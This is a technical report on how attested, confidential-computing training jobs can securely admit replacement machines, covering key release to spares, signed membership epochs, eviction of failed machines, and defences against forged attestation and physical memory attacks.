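Many cloud key-management services can release a key to a client they have authenticated but can't encrypt it to a public key supplied by someone else. C8s has a direct mode for customers of these services, in which the broker sends its own attestation report to the service, receives the key unencrypted, and forwards it to the machine over an encrypted connection. Because the broker keeps each key in memory only during the transfer, an attacker inside it couldn't read keys from earlier transfers, but could read every key that passed through until someone noticed.

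In the direct mode, the owner also has to trust the broker to refuse a bad machine, because the owner's service checks the broker's evidence and never receives the spare's. The wrapped mode is clearly better for model weights.

Either mode can delay a replacement if a service is down. Asad and colleagues run the broker as a pair of replicas, each of which can answer requests alone. If both fail at once, the broker's signing key is lost. Someone must then attest a new broker by hand, and the machines in the run need new certificates from it.

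### An idle spare can request keys too

Withholding a key from a spare does little good if the spare can get it on request. None of the three C8s conditions requires a machine to have joined the run. A spare with the same hardware and software as the working machines meets all three as soon as it attests, so an attacker who controls it could request the missing keys at any time. A sample policy from NVIDIA has the same limitation, since it releases the disk key to any virtual machine with the right launch measurement.

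The broker therefore needs a fourth condition, a current approval from the service that performs the promotion check. In the wrapped mode, the owner's service can enforce this condition itself and compare the number of releases with the number of machines the job has lost. An attacker could still cause a failure and try to get a compromised spare promoted, but the theft would interrupt training and leave a record.

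This check can be done without putting the owner's service on the critical path. The service could encrypt the checkpoint key to each spare's public key in advance and give the ciphertext to the promotion service, which would send it to the spare at promotion. The promotion service couldn't decrypt the key, and the spare couldn't do so before promotion because it wouldn't have the ciphertext. If a spare restarted, it would have a new public key, so the owner's service would have to encrypt the checkpoint key again.

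C8s doesn't include this arrangement, but the arrangement needs only the wrapping that C8s already does. The direct mode couldn't support it, because the broker would have to store the readable key for days.

### Four arrangements compared

No source has compared the arrangements in the table below or measured how long key delivery takes in a training job. The comparison is this report's own analysis, based on the designs above. It assumes that every spare has already attested, holds an identity key and a certificate, and can't obtain a withheld key before promotion.

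| What the spare holds | Steps left at promotion | Dependence on the key broker at promotion | Loss if someone breaks into the idle spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job secrets | Obtain all keys, download and unpack the image, start the training process, load the data and model state | Needed for every key | The spare's identity |
| Encrypted copies without their keys | Obtain all keys, decrypt the copies, start the training process, load any newer model state | Needed for every key | The spare's identity, and ciphertext that the storage operator already has |
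| Image and data keys, but no checkpoint key | Obtain the checkpoint key or receive model state from peers, finish the setup that depends on rank | Needed once, or not at all if peers send the state | The code and the dataset |
| Every key | Load the model state, finish the setup that depends on rank | Not needed | The code, the dataset and every checkpoint the keys cover |

Giving a spare **no job secrets** is the safest choice and the slowest, because the spare can't start a training process in advance without the code. Preparing spares in advance saved 24 seconds in Kim and colleagues' 64-GPU test. If every failure needed a spare, losing those 24 seconds each time would lower effective training time by 0.2 percentage points with a failure every 3.1 hours, and by 2.2 points with one every 18 minutes. Downloading and unpacking the image would add to the loss. Larger jobs would probably lose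 more because they take longer to warm up.

A spare can store encrypted copies of the image, the dataset and the latest checkpoint without exposing anything new, so it doesn't have to download them when it joins the run. It needs no key to fetch ciphertext, so it can replace its copy of the checkpoint whenever the job saves a new one. The image and the dataset change less often.

However, the operator has to keep the job's secrets separate from the operating system. NVIDIA encrypts the virtual machine's root disk, so the system can't finish starting until the broker releases the disk key. If the broker withheld that key until promotion, the job would have to wait for much of the boot. If the job's files are on a separate encrypted volume, the spare can boot, attest its processor and GPUs, and wait with that volume locked.

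Holding the image and data keys in advance suits a hot spare, which needs the code to prepare. A warm spare that has already installed an encrypted image must also have held the image key at least once. Deleting the key after unpacking protects other images encrypted with it, but not the code already on the machine.

One option is to give a spare every key before it is needed. The argument for this is that the working machines already hold the same keys. Adding four spares to 1,024 machines gives an attacker only 0.4% more targets, and adding two to 128 gives 1.6% more. If all machines are equally hard to break into, the spares add little risk, and recovery is faster and can continue during a broker outage.

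But a spare may be easier to break into than a working machine. Tampering with a working machine is likely to stop the job and attract attention, while an attacker with physical access could work on an idle one for days. The argument also depends on every working machine having every key. If each holds only the key to its own part of the model, a spare with all the keys is a more valuable target than any of them.

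A spare that holds every key still partly depends on the broker. In C8s the broker also renews certificates, which last for hours, so the spare could join during a short broker outage but not a long one.

An idle machine that holds keys must also keep them out of unprotected storage. NVIDIA disables login, swap space and unneeded network ports, and keeps temporary files in encrypted memory. The host can still read the application logs, so a program that wrote a key or a training example to them would reveal it to the host.

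### What a rehearsal exposes

TrainMover's practice iteration requires the training code, a checkpoint and recorded messages from other ranks, but these need not reveal the trained model.

The recordings date from the start of the job, so if training starts from random parameters, they contain almost nothing the model learns later. They could still reveal the architecture and something about the first batches of data. The recordings are more sensitive if the job continues training an existing model, because its parameters are valuable from the first iteration.

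The checkpoint can also be an early one, because the spare discards its practice state when it is promoted. The owner could supply the first checkpoint, or random parameters of the right size, and make the recordings in a separate run on artificial text. The spare could then rehearse with only the image key.

Nobody appears to have tested the rehearsal, but it should work for models that perform the same operations whatever the input. It is less certain to work for mixture-of-experts models, which use the input to choose the few specialised parts of the network that process each piece of text. Lao and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, because training frameworks can reserve fixed-size buffers for each part. Any setup that the rehearsal missed would happen when the spare is promoted.

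### In-memory checkpoints

Fast recovery systems keep copies of the model state in memory, which determines where a replacement gets its state and whether it needs a checkpoint key. *TierCheck* (2026) describes a system that restores state from the machine's own memory if it can, then from the memory of a designated peer, and from remote storage only if both copies are gone.

If a working machine holds the peer copy of the state, that copy gives an idle spare no secrets. PHOENIX (Xie and colleagues), for example, rebuilds a lost machine's state from a working peer's copy of the optimiser state and the parameters on healthy ranks, without reading a stored checkpoint. In Meta's fault-tolerant design (Salpekar and colleagues), a recovering replica also fetches the latest state from the healthy replicas.

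In both systems, session keys could protect the transfer, so the replacement could resume without a checkpoint key, though it might need one later to save its own state. Meta's job saves a checkpoint about every half hour, which leaves time to obtain the key in the background. Only one replica has to save the model and optimiser state, so many machines might never need a key for that state.

The peers would then be releasing the model themselves. They should require the same promotion approval the broker would require, because a certificate shows only that the machine attested.

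Other systems can't avoid needing the checkpoint key. In TrainMover, a replacement has to load its state from remote storage if no second copy of the optimiser state is in memory. Recovery then has to wait for the key unless the spare already holds it. *TierCheck*'s last resort also needs the key.

An idle spare has plenty of free memory, so an operator may want to store checkpoint copies there. This is safe if the working machines first encrypt the copies with a key that the spare lacks, so that the spare handles only ciphertext. The encryption would take time on the working machines, and no source reports a measurement of how much.

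That protection isn't possible if the idle machine has to compute with the model. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a current copy of the model on "shadow" machines, which have CPUs but no training GPUs. Network switches copy passing gradients to these machines, which apply the same updates as the GPUs, so the system has a new checkpoint after every iteration.

Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that ordinary checkpointing at its best frequency would waste more than 300,000 GPU hours in a run like Llama 3's, and that their system would reduce this to 4,367. But each shadow machine must be able to read its part of the model at all times. In their tests, one machine was enough for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, so a single break-in would expose that entire model. Larger models are split among several machines.

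If two training machines encrypt their connection with a session key, a switch can still copy the packets, but the shadow machine can't read them without that key. An attested version would have to share session keys with the shadow machines or use a common group key. Because shadow machines hold the same secrets as working ones, the owner should apply the same admission standards to both, except that shadow machines don't need the GPU checks.

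### Keys for one part or one period

A checkpoint key can be limited to one part of the model. In one of Wan and colleagues' test configurations, a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 machines with 16 GPUs each is divided by layers into eight stages. If all 16 GPUs in a machine work on the same stage, the machine uses about one eighth of the parameters. It also uses 1/128 of the optimiser state, assuming the job divides this evenly among all GPUs. A machine with a key for only those pieces couldn't decrypt the rest of the checkpoint.

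A spare's role isn't known in advance, so giving it keys early would mean giving it the keys to every stage. Even rehearsing just the first, middle and last stages with real parameters would require three of the eight stage keys. A spare can be limited to one stage's key only if the broker waits until the spare has a role and then releases the matching key.

A spare can still receive the whole encrypted checkpoint before it is needed. If the job stores 12 bytes for each parameter, four for the parameter and eight for two optimiser values, the checkpoint takes 840 GB, which would fit in the 2 TB of memory on each of ByteDance's machines. The spare could then receive only the keys to its own part when it is promoted.

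The other option is to limit each key to one period, for example by encrypting every checkpoint with a new key. C8s has an optional scheme for client messages that could be used for this. The sender encrypts the message once and attaches a copy of the message key for each recipient, wrapped to that recipient's public key. Each extra recipient adds about 64 bytes, so a checkpoint for 128 working machines and two spares would need about 8.3 KB of wrapped keys. The job could send the spares' copies to the promotion service instead of attaching them to the checkpoint, and it could exclude an evicted machine when it wraps the next key.

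Using a new key for each checkpoint gives limited protection, because a single checkpoint from late in the run contains nearly the whole trained model. It also achieves little if every spare receives every key. With one checkpoint every half hour, a spare that waits 3.3 days would collect about 158 keys.

Period keys can help even when a spare's role isn't known in advance. The spare could hold the key to an early checkpoint for its rehearsal and receive the newest key at promotion. Someone who broke into it while it waited could then read only the early checkpoint. The owner would need to keep the older keys too, in case the latest checkpoint was corrupt and the job had to go back to a previous one.

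## How does the replacement join the running job, and how is the failed machine shut out?

Even with every key it needs, a promoted spare can't train until the surviving machines connect to it. They have to add it to their communication groups and stop exchanging data with the machine it replaces. Three published systems show how to change the groups quickly, but their papers don't describe authenticating the new machine, so an attested run has to add that step.

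### Why communication groups have fixed members

When a job creates a communication group, the library maps the memory of particular GPUs so that they can write to each other directly, and it plans routes through the network cards and switches between them. A replacement has different memory and may be connected to a different switch, so the old mappings and routes don't work for it.

Building a group again is slow. Lao and colleagues timed the setup on eight machines with 64 GPUs, where each machine belonged to seven groups. It took about 50 seconds:

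- 2.5 seconds for the first contact between processes
- 9.4 seconds to discover the layout of the network
- 21.5 seconds for connections inside the machines
- 17.1 seconds for connections between machines

Much of this work is unrelated to the machine that failed. An operator could build a second set of groups in the background, but they would take up GPU memory, and large jobs have little to spare.

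### Three ways to change a group

TrainMover changes as few connections as possible:

1. The surviving machines open ordinary TCP connections to the spare and exchange information about the network. They store it in CPU memory, so training continues and needs no extra GPU memory.
2. Each machine compares the old layout with the new one and lists the connections that have to change. The spare connects its own GPUs to each other.
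3. At the switch, the neighbours of the departed machine replace their direct links to it with links to the spare. All other connections stay as they were.

In an example with four surviving machines, only the two next to the departing one change links. A hot spare can prepare before a failure, without knowing its role, because the machines in a job have the same internal layout. If the job spreads its pipeline stages (consecutive blocks of layers) over several machines, a few links to neighbouring stages have to wait until the spare has a role.

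PHOENIX rebuilds the groups but keeps the surviving processes running. A separate control service stores failure notices, node assignments and a number for each recovery, called a recovery epoch. After a failure, the nodes pause between training steps, and each publishes a description of the part of the model it holds. The system adds a spare, rebuilds the groups, and uses these descriptions to find the state the spare needs. It doesn't search by rank, because ranks can change during the rebuild.

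Xie and colleagues require all nodes to agree on one layout and every part of the state to have exactly one owner before the run resumes. Recoveries run one at a time, so recovery from a second failure has to wait for the next recovery epoch. Rebuilding the groups takes most of the recovery time.

In Meta's fault-tolerant design, a failed replica rebuilds its own groups while the others train. Only the all-reduce connects the replicas, adding up their gradients and giving each replica the sum. Salpekar and colleagues wrote a version of it in which the CPU manages the list of participants and the GPU moves the data, because NCCL couldn't add and remove participants the way they needed.

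While a returning replica copies the model, the others would normally move ahead of it. Meta's protocol avoids this with a zero gradient. Suppose that eleven of twelve replicas are healthy and about to train step n:

1. Every replica reports its next step number through a consensus service, which gives all of them the same view of the job. The replicas with the highest number count as healthy.
2. The healthy replicas compute their gradients, g₁ to g₁₁. Meanwhile, the returning replica copies their state from the end of step n − 1, which stays the same until they apply the new gradients.
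3. The returning replica contributes a gradient of zero, so all twelve receive the same sum, G = g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0.
4. Each replica applies the same update to the same state. All twelve therefore hold the same model at the end of step n, and they train step n + 1 together.

If copying takes longer than a step, the healthy replicas may wait up to a set limit. The consensus service must also be fast, because the replicas use it at every step. An early version took 9 seconds in an emulation of 100,000 GPUs, and Meta's engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds.

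### The join sequence with authentication

All three systems act on control messages, so an attacker who could forge those messages could do a lot of damage. In Meta's protocol, a false replica that reported step 1,000,000 would make every genuine replica appear out of date, and the genuine replicas would try to copy its state. A company that trusts its own network may accept this risk, but in an attested run, the network's operator is assumed to be untrustworthy.

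The following sequence combines these recovery methods with the attested service that performs the promotion check:

1. The scheduler reports that machine 57 has failed and proposes a spare.
2. The promotion service runs the promotion check on the spare.
3. If the spare passes, the service signs a new membership list. The list links each range of ranks to the public key of the machine that holds it. It also carries the membership epoch, a counter that rises whenever the set of admitted machines changes. If the run was in epoch 41, the list for epoch 42 omits machine 57 and gives ranks 456 to 463 to the spare.
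4. Each surviving machine checks the signature and accepts the list only if its epoch is higher than the current one. It then closes any connections to machine 57 and deletes their keys.
5. The spare connects to its new neighbours. Each side proves that it holds the private key for a public key on the list, and the two agree on new session keys. They include the epoch in the calculation, so machines in different epochs can't arrive at the same key.
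6. The spare receives the model state over encrypted connections from machines on the list, and checks that all of it belongs to the same training step.
7. Training resumes once every member has confirmed that it is ready in epoch 42.

The other processes can also use the list to see which machine now holds rank 459, since the rank number alone doesn't identify the machine. In C8s, by Asad and colleagues, the verifier already signs a similar list of attested machines' public keys for clients outside the cluster. A version for training would also need to include ranks and an epoch.

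In TrainMover, a spare contacts the surviving machines before it is promoted. An attested version could allow this contact based on the spare's certificate, but the surviving machines should send the spare only network information until it appears on the membership list.

Encrypting the state transfer is easier in some systems than in others. Meta's returning replica copies state from CPU memory over HTTP, so an encrypting proxy like the one in C8s could protect the transfer. TrainMover uses remote direct memory access, which would bypass such a proxy.

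### What an untrusted scheduler may control

TrainMover's controller detects failures, assigns roles, starts migrations and distributes network information. In an attested run, an untrusted scheduler could keep most of this work as long as it can't decide who is a member:

| Step | May the scheduler control it? | What it could do by misusing this control |
|---|---|---|
| Report a failure | Yes, as a proposal | Have healthy machines evicted and waste time |
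| Choose a spare | Yes, among those that pass the promotion check | Pick a slow or distant machine |
| Propose ranks | Yes, if the promotion service confirms that each rank has one holder | Make communication slower |
| Start virtual machines and carry encrypted traffic | Yes | Stall the job |
| Approve the spare and raise the epoch | No | Admit any machine it likes |
| Create session keys | No | Read or alter the traffic |
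| Give the signal to resume | Yes, once all members have confirmed the new list | Delay training |

The promotion service also needs stronger coordination than the C8s verifier. Asad and colleagues run two copies of the verifier without a consensus protocol, because either copy can issue a certificate without affecting the other's decisions. Two copies of the promotion service, however, have to agree before either signs a membership list. Otherwise, each could sign a list for epoch 42 with a different spare at ranks 456 to 463, and the surviving machines could split between the two lists. Meta's 0.7 seconds suggests that agreement needn't take long, even in a very large job.

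The counter must also keep its value when the service restarts. If it went back to 1, machines in epoch 42 would reject every new list, which would keep out unapproved machines but also block replacements.

### Existing systems with peer verification

NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes how participants in NVIDIA FLARE, NVIDIA's software for federated learning, check each other before a job starts:

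1. Each participant generates a token from its attestation report when it starts up. The software supports AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Azure's confidential containers.
2. Each client sends its token to the server when it registers.
3. When someone submits a job, the server checks the tokens of the clients that the job would use.
4. If all of them pass, the server sends the tokens to those clients. Each client checks the server and the other clients against its own policy and can refuse to take part.
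5. The server leaves out any client that refuses, then decides whether enough participants remain.

A federated job joins organisations that each set their own policy, so every participant needs a chance to refuse. In a synchronous training run, the model's owner sets one policy for all machines. A federated job may also go ahead without a client that refuses, whereas a synchronous run has to fill every rank.

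If every machine in a large run checked all its peers, they would also repeat a lot of work. A membership list signed by one attested service avoids this.

FLARE's published workflow verifies participants when a job is deployed but includes no procedure for replacing one while the job runs. To support replacement, the server would have to repeat the peer check for each replacement and require a new token, because a token made at startup could be days old.

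A limited search found no published training system that combines attestation with hot replacement. The nearest result, *SENTINEL* (2026), adds checks to a fault-tolerant system for training on loosely connected computers. In its experiment, training of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 workers continued even though 37.5% of the workers in most stages were malicious. *SENTINEL* checks the values that workers send, so an attested run could use it alongside attestation, which checks the workers' hardware and software.

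### Shutting out the failed machine

A machine that appears to have failed may still be working. Suppose machine 57 loses its network link for two minutes and the job replaces it. When the link returns, the machine's virtual machine is still running, and its certificate may be valid for several more hours. An operator could deliberately produce the same situation by pausing the virtual machine and resuming it later.

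Machine 57 would pass attestation again, because its hardware is genuine and its software has the approved measurement. The other machines have to refuse it because it is no longer a member.

Machine 57 still has the membership list for epoch 41, so its former peers can shut it out by rejecting messages from that epoch. The epoch has to be part of the calculation that produces the session keys, so that a machine without a place on the new list can't produce a valid message. If the epoch were only a number in the message header, a dishonest sender could change it to 42.

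With direct memory access, a network card can write incoming data to GPU memory before any software checks an epoch number, so the surviving machines must also close the old link. TrainMover already replaces the links to a departed machine and releases the resources behind them. After that, machine 57 has no connection over which to write.

Certificate expiry is a slower safeguard, but it would not stop machine 57 in C8s as it stands. C8s renews the certificate of any machine that passes attestation, so machine 57 could keep renewing indefinitely. To prevent this, the verifier should keep a record of evicted machines, identified by their processors and GPUs, and refuse to renew their certificates. A machine that returns after repair needs a new key pair and a place on a later membership list.

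Removing the old machine and adding the new one should happen in the same epoch. If the spare joined first, two machines could briefly hold ranks 456 to 463, and both might send gradients. This would break Xie and colleagues' rule that every part of the state has exactly one owner.

An evicted machine could also overwrite newer checkpoint data with an old copy, for example if machine 57 resumes in the middle of a save. The storage operator is untrustworthy, so the job can't rely on storage to refuse the write. Instead, each checkpoint should record its epoch and training step, protected by a key that the evicted machine doesn't have. A machine that loads the checkpoint can then detect the old data.

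Some evictions will remove the wrong machine. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures to test a tool that finds the cause of a hang, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the remaining cases, the faulty server was in a small group of candidates, so evicting the whole group would shut out some good machines.

### Pairwise keys or one group key

The work needed to evict a machine depends on whether the job uses pairwise session keys, one for each connected pair of machines, or a group key shared by all members.

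| | Pairwise keys | One group key |
|---|---|---|
| Keys on each machine | One for each neighbour | One |
| To evict a machine | Its neighbours delete their keys | Every remaining member needs a new key |
| To admit a spare | The spare agrees on a key with each neighbour | The spare receives the new group key |
| What one stolen key exposes | Traffic between two machines | All traffic that uses the key |
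| Can the receiver identify the sender? | Yes | Only if members also sign their messages |

Training doesn't need most of the 8,128 keys it would take to connect every pair among 128 machines. NCCL often arranges a group as a ring, in which each GPU sends to one neighbour and receives from another. A machine in seven groups would have at most 14 neighbours if each group formed a single ring through it. Replacing that machine would then change at most 14 keys, and the rest of the job would keep its existing keys. Those keys would normally still carry the old epoch, so the unaffected pairs have to confirm the new epoch or derive a fresh key from their existing one.

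Pairwise keys seem better for gradients, because evicting a machine affects few others and a stolen key exposes little. A group key makes more sense for data that every member has to read.

Encrypting the traffic slows training under either choice. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied this slowdown on up to four GPUs. A ring all-reduce among N GPUs takes 2(N − 1) steps, or six for four GPUs, and in each step the sender encrypts the data and the receiver decrypts it. Training iterations took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest GPT-2 model. Sending gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced the slowdown for that model to about three times.

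Asad and Grunseid found a far lower overhead, 10 to 13%, on eight Blackwell GPUs, so the overhead depends heavily on the hardware. Neither study covers traffic between machines, which is where a replacement needs its new keys. The keys between GPUs inside the spare can be set up before it is promoted.

A group key also creates a risk when a spare takes over a rank. Lee and colleagues describe encryption with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that requires a different message number each time it uses a key. If each rank counts its own messages and the spare starts from zero at rank 459 with the old group key, it would repeat numbers that machine 57 had used with that key. An attacker could then learn about the data and forge messages. Using a new group key in each epoch prevents this.

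### Removing a member from a group key

The usual reference for changing a group key is Messaging Layer Security (MLS), which the IETF published as RFC 9420 in 2023 for encrypted group messaging. MLS places the members at the leaves of a tree. Each branching point can have a key pair, and only members below it know the private key.

To remove machine 57, another member discards the key pairs between machine 57 and the top of the tree. It then creates new secrets along its own path to the top and encrypts them for the remaining members. Machine 57 has no key to decrypt them, so it can't calculate the next group key. In a tree of 128 machines with no other gaps, this takes at most 12 encryptions, compared with 127 if a new key were sent to each surviving machine separately.

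At that size, either method should be fast, and the simpler one may be good enough. MLS also suits replacements because a single change can remove one member and add another, and each change starts a new epoch with new keys. A waiting spare can publish a public key in advance, so the others can add it without first exchanging messages with it. But MLS was built for messaging, and a training system would still need software to pass the MLS keys to whatever encrypts the gradients.

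### Secrets left on the evicted machine

Changing the keys protects future traffic, but machine 57 may still hold its part of the model, some training data and any storage keys it received. What happens to them depends on the state of the machine:

- If the approved software still responds, the promotion service can order it to delete its keys and shut down. A signed confirmation is useful evidence, provided nobody has broken into the virtual machine.
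- If the virtual machine has stopped, the processor no longer has the key to its memory. What remains in the server's memory is ciphertext, and files on an encrypted disk stay locked.
- If the virtual machine is hung, paused or cut off from the network, its secrets remain in memory. The host still can't read them directly, but someone who had already broken into the virtual machine could.

Asad and colleagues describe GPU memory as encrypted in confidential mode, while Lee and colleagues treat it as safe because it is inside the GPU's package. A reset should clear the memory before anyone else uses the GPU, but the owner has to rely on NVIDIA's firmware to do this.

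The owner can't make an untrustworthy operator switch a machine off. The approved software could instead delete its keys if it goes too long without a signed message from the promotion service. This would work after a network failure, but a paused virtual machine can't delete anything until the operator resumes it.

The owner should therefore assume that an evicted machine keeps everything it had. Later checkpoints need a new key, and so does any new data that machine 57 does not need to read.

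### One swap in seconds

Nobody appears to have timed an attested replacement from start to finish. The table combines measurements from different systems with estimates for the steps that lack measurements. It assumes that the hot spare has already attested and that another machine has a copy of the model state in memory.

| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure by timeout | 60 | Measured setting: Meta's fault-tolerant system |
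| Find the failed machine | up to 5 | Measured: Meta's analysis tool, on jobs of 32,000 GPUs or more |
| Run the promotion check | 1 | Estimated |
| Agree on the new membership | 0.7 | Measured: Meta's consensus service at about 100,000 GPUs |
| Set up session keys | 1 | Estimated |
| Switch connections, restore state and resume | up to 30 | Measured: TrainMover on 1,024 GPUs, without encryption |
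| Encrypt the state transfer | up to 4 | Estimated |
| Repeat the interrupted step | 20 | Measured: typical step in Meta's large jobs |
| Total | about 122 | Mixed |

In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 machines, each machine needs about 35 GB of parameters and 4.4 GB of optimiser state. Sending both encrypted would take about 4 seconds at an assumed 10 GB per second.

The promotion check, membership agreement, session keys and encryption together take 6.7 seconds. If every failure needed a replacement, these steps would lower effective training time by 0.06 percentage points at one failure every 3.1 hours and by 0.6 points at one every 18 minutes. Reducing the detection timeout from 60 seconds to 30 would save more than four times the time these steps take.

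Replacing several machines at once need not take much longer than replacing one. Lao and colleagues moved between 4% and 33% of a job's GPUs in planned migrations, and the job paused for at most 6.15 seconds because the new machines received their state in parallel. After a group eviction, the promotion service could also check all the spares in parallel and admit them in a single epoch.

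## How could an attacker use a replacement to get into the cluster?

Replacement lets an attacker keep trying for weeks during training to get a bad machine past the verifier. If the run never changed its members, the attacker would have to succeed before training began. One success is enough, because an admitted machine receives model state and training data.

### Repeated chances

The Llama 3 job had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Suppose that each one led to a replacement, that the attacker offered a bad machine every time, and that the verifier wrongly accepted each with an independent probability of 0.1%. The chance of at least one admission would be

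1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴¹⁹ ≈ 34%

A check that is right 99.9% of the time would still leave about one chance in three that a bad machine joins.

This is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 34% to 68% of interruptions remove a machine, as at ByteDance, the run makes 142 to 285 replacements and the chance falls to between 13% and 25%. If the attacker can supply only one in ten of the 419 replacements, the chance is about 4%. In a larger run on 100,000 GPUs, 10 to 55 replacements a day for 54 days would raise the chance to between 42% and 95%.

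There may also be more attempts than replacements. Spares attest while they wait, so a bad machine that attested every ten minutes would make 419 attempts in under three days, even if nothing in the run failed. The verifier should therefore stop answering a machine after several refusals until someone examines it. It can't stop after the first refusal, because a good machine may fail for a while after a firmware update.

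The weakest assumption is that the attempts are independent, because a verifier applies fixed rules and normally gives the same answer to the same evidence. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack on AMD servers that can forge attestation reports and works every time. An attacker with such a method needs only one attempt. Repeating a method that the verifier already blocks gains nothing from the other 418 attempts. If 0.1% is instead the chance that the verifier has any flaw the attacker can use, the risk for the whole run stays at 0.1%, however many machines the attacker offers.

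However, new flaws do come to light during a long run, and an attacker can use a replacement to exploit one that nobody knew about when the first machines joined.

### Causing failures to force a swap

An operator can make a machine fail at will, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The verifier receives nothing suspicious, since the failure looks ordinary and the spare that replaces the machine may present genuine attestation evidence.

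By forcing swaps, the attacker controls when a spare joins and, through an untrusted scheduler, which spare joins. Over many swaps, the run could move onto machines that an accomplice can reach. If the owner limits each checkpoint key to one stage of the model, forced swaps could also move one compromised machine through all the stages in turn. To prevent this, the owner's key service can record the first stage each machine serves and refuse it the keys to any other stage. A machine that has never served could still take any stage.

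An alarm for unusual replacement rates helps if the promotion service counts the replacements, since the operator could falsify its own log. If 1,024 machines each fail at a rate of 0.12% a day, an alarm set at seven replacements in one day should go off by chance less than once in nine years. But an attacker who forced two extra replacements every day would have a 63% chance of never triggering it during a 54-day run.

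A weekly count works better. The expected number of swaps is 8.6 a week, and chance alone produces 17 or more in fewer than 1% of weeks. The same attacker would push the count to 17 or more in about 99% of weeks. An attacker who forced only one swap a week would escape both alarms.

Real failure rates vary more than this calculation assumes. On Meta's larger research cluster, the 30-day average failure rate changed sevenfold, so a faulty driver could set off the alarm for weeks. The alarm should therefore prompt someone to investigate recent swaps, but it should not block further ones. A strict daily limit on swaps would let an attacker stop the run by using it up.

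### Tampering with a machine in storage or repair

An attacker can reach a machine in storage or repair more easily than one running in the cluster. The verifier should reject a machine whose software has been changed. However, the attestation evidence identifies the processor and GPUs but not the memory modules or motherboard, and several published attacks exploit physical access to these last two.

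The BadRAM attack (2024) requires access to a server's memory modules or, on some systems, only privileged software access. According to Tom's Hardware's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs*, an insider at a cloud provider could use the attack to fake attestation reports on AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware fixes and recommends memory modules that lock their configuration data. The fixed firmware checks the memory after each reset, and a flag in the attestation report shows whether the check succeeded. The admission policy should require the flag to show success.

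Battering RAM (2025), an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, breaks the confidentiality and integrity of protected memory on AMD's SEV-SNP and on Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs. According to KU Leuven, the attack needs limited access to the motherboard and equipment that costs less than 50 euros. The university names maintenance staff as one possible route and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

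In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a reply to the same research team, AMD says it plans no fix because the attack is outside the threat model. Intel also considers the attack out of scope but points to an optional integrity mode on its newer server processors, which adds protection against this kind of attack.

The attack in *TEE.fail* (2025) requires physical access to a running server and equipment worth less than $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report recovering secrets from protected memory on recent Intel and AMD servers. They also obtained attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel rated as fully up to date. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang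 and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how its existing processors encrypt memory.

Gu and colleagues consider probing a GPU's memory difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but the keys that unlock the model pass through the processor's memory.

Researchers have since found more physical attacks. The Hacker News describes one, DDRop, which works against both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine.

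AMD did issue fixes for another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), although it considers that attack out of scope too. On one older processor series, the fix doesn't change the boot loader's version number, so a policy that checks only that number can't distinguish patched machines from unpatched ones. The advisory points to a status flag instead, apparently the same one AMD added for BadRAM.

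### Repair and custody

After a repair, the owner should enrol the machine as if it were new. Replacing a processor or GPU changes an identity that the verifier can check, but replacing memory or a motherboard may not, so the repair itself has to trigger the new enrolment.

The owner should also remove the identity of any processor that leaves the cluster. Otherwise, someone could buy the discarded part and present it as an approved machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) recommends withdrawing approval when an organisation sells or retires a machine, and suggests resetting any stored platform information that an attacker could use to forge reports.

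New enrolment can confirm that the parts are genuine and the firmware is current, but not that nobody opened the machine last month, because an attack may leave no trace. The only evidence for that period is a custody record, which lists where the machine was, who could touch it and when. The record is useful only if someone independent of the people it lists keeps it, for example by controlling the locks and cameras.

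No published study appears to have measured how well custody records protect training machines. Asad and colleagues trust anyone with physical access. Without custody records, that trust has to extend to repair companies, and a machine may leave the building for repair.

An owner with very valuable weights could keep repaired machines out of the run and use them for other work. At 1.23 replacements a day, a run of 1,024 machines would lose about 66 in 54 days, or 6% of the total. Machines that left the run only for software tests and were never opened could still return. This policy avoids the risk from repair shops, but people could also tamper with new machines in factories and warehouses.

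### Passing on another machine's evidence

An attacker with a bad machine may also have access to a good one. If the bad machine forwards the verifier's nonce to the good one and returns the answer, the verifier receives a genuine, recent report. The attack normally fails at the next step, because the report is tied to a private key that never leaves the good machine. It can still succeed if a bug in the approved software reveals the key.

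The GPUs are a weaker point. Chuang and colleagues passed a check of NVIDIA's confidential mode using GPU evidence from a different computer, while their own GPU work ran unprotected. They first had to break the processor's attestation, which normally shows that honest software collected the GPU evidence. The owner can make this attack harder by recording which eight GPUs belong with which processor and refusing any other combination.

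The owner's list of approved processors, made at enrolment, also helps here. Intel recommends that platform owners identify the certificates of machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that since they disclosed TEE.fail, users of these protections seem to have moved towards checking a machine's location or cloud provider. They describe a list of particular processors in secure places as a stricter option.

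Sakurai's design implements such a list. The organisation that manages the machines signs a certificate for each processor's permanent identifier. During attestation, the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the manufacturer's certificates or the report. If an attacker combines a report from one machine with the organisation's public certificate for another, the identifiers don't match.

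The comparison added about 5 milliseconds to verification on Intel hardware, and checking a list of withdrawn certificates added less than 1 millisecond more. Sakurai measured this on a prototype and works for a company in this field, but even a much slower version would fit within the recovery budget. The prototype covers only processors, so the owner would have to list GPUs separately.

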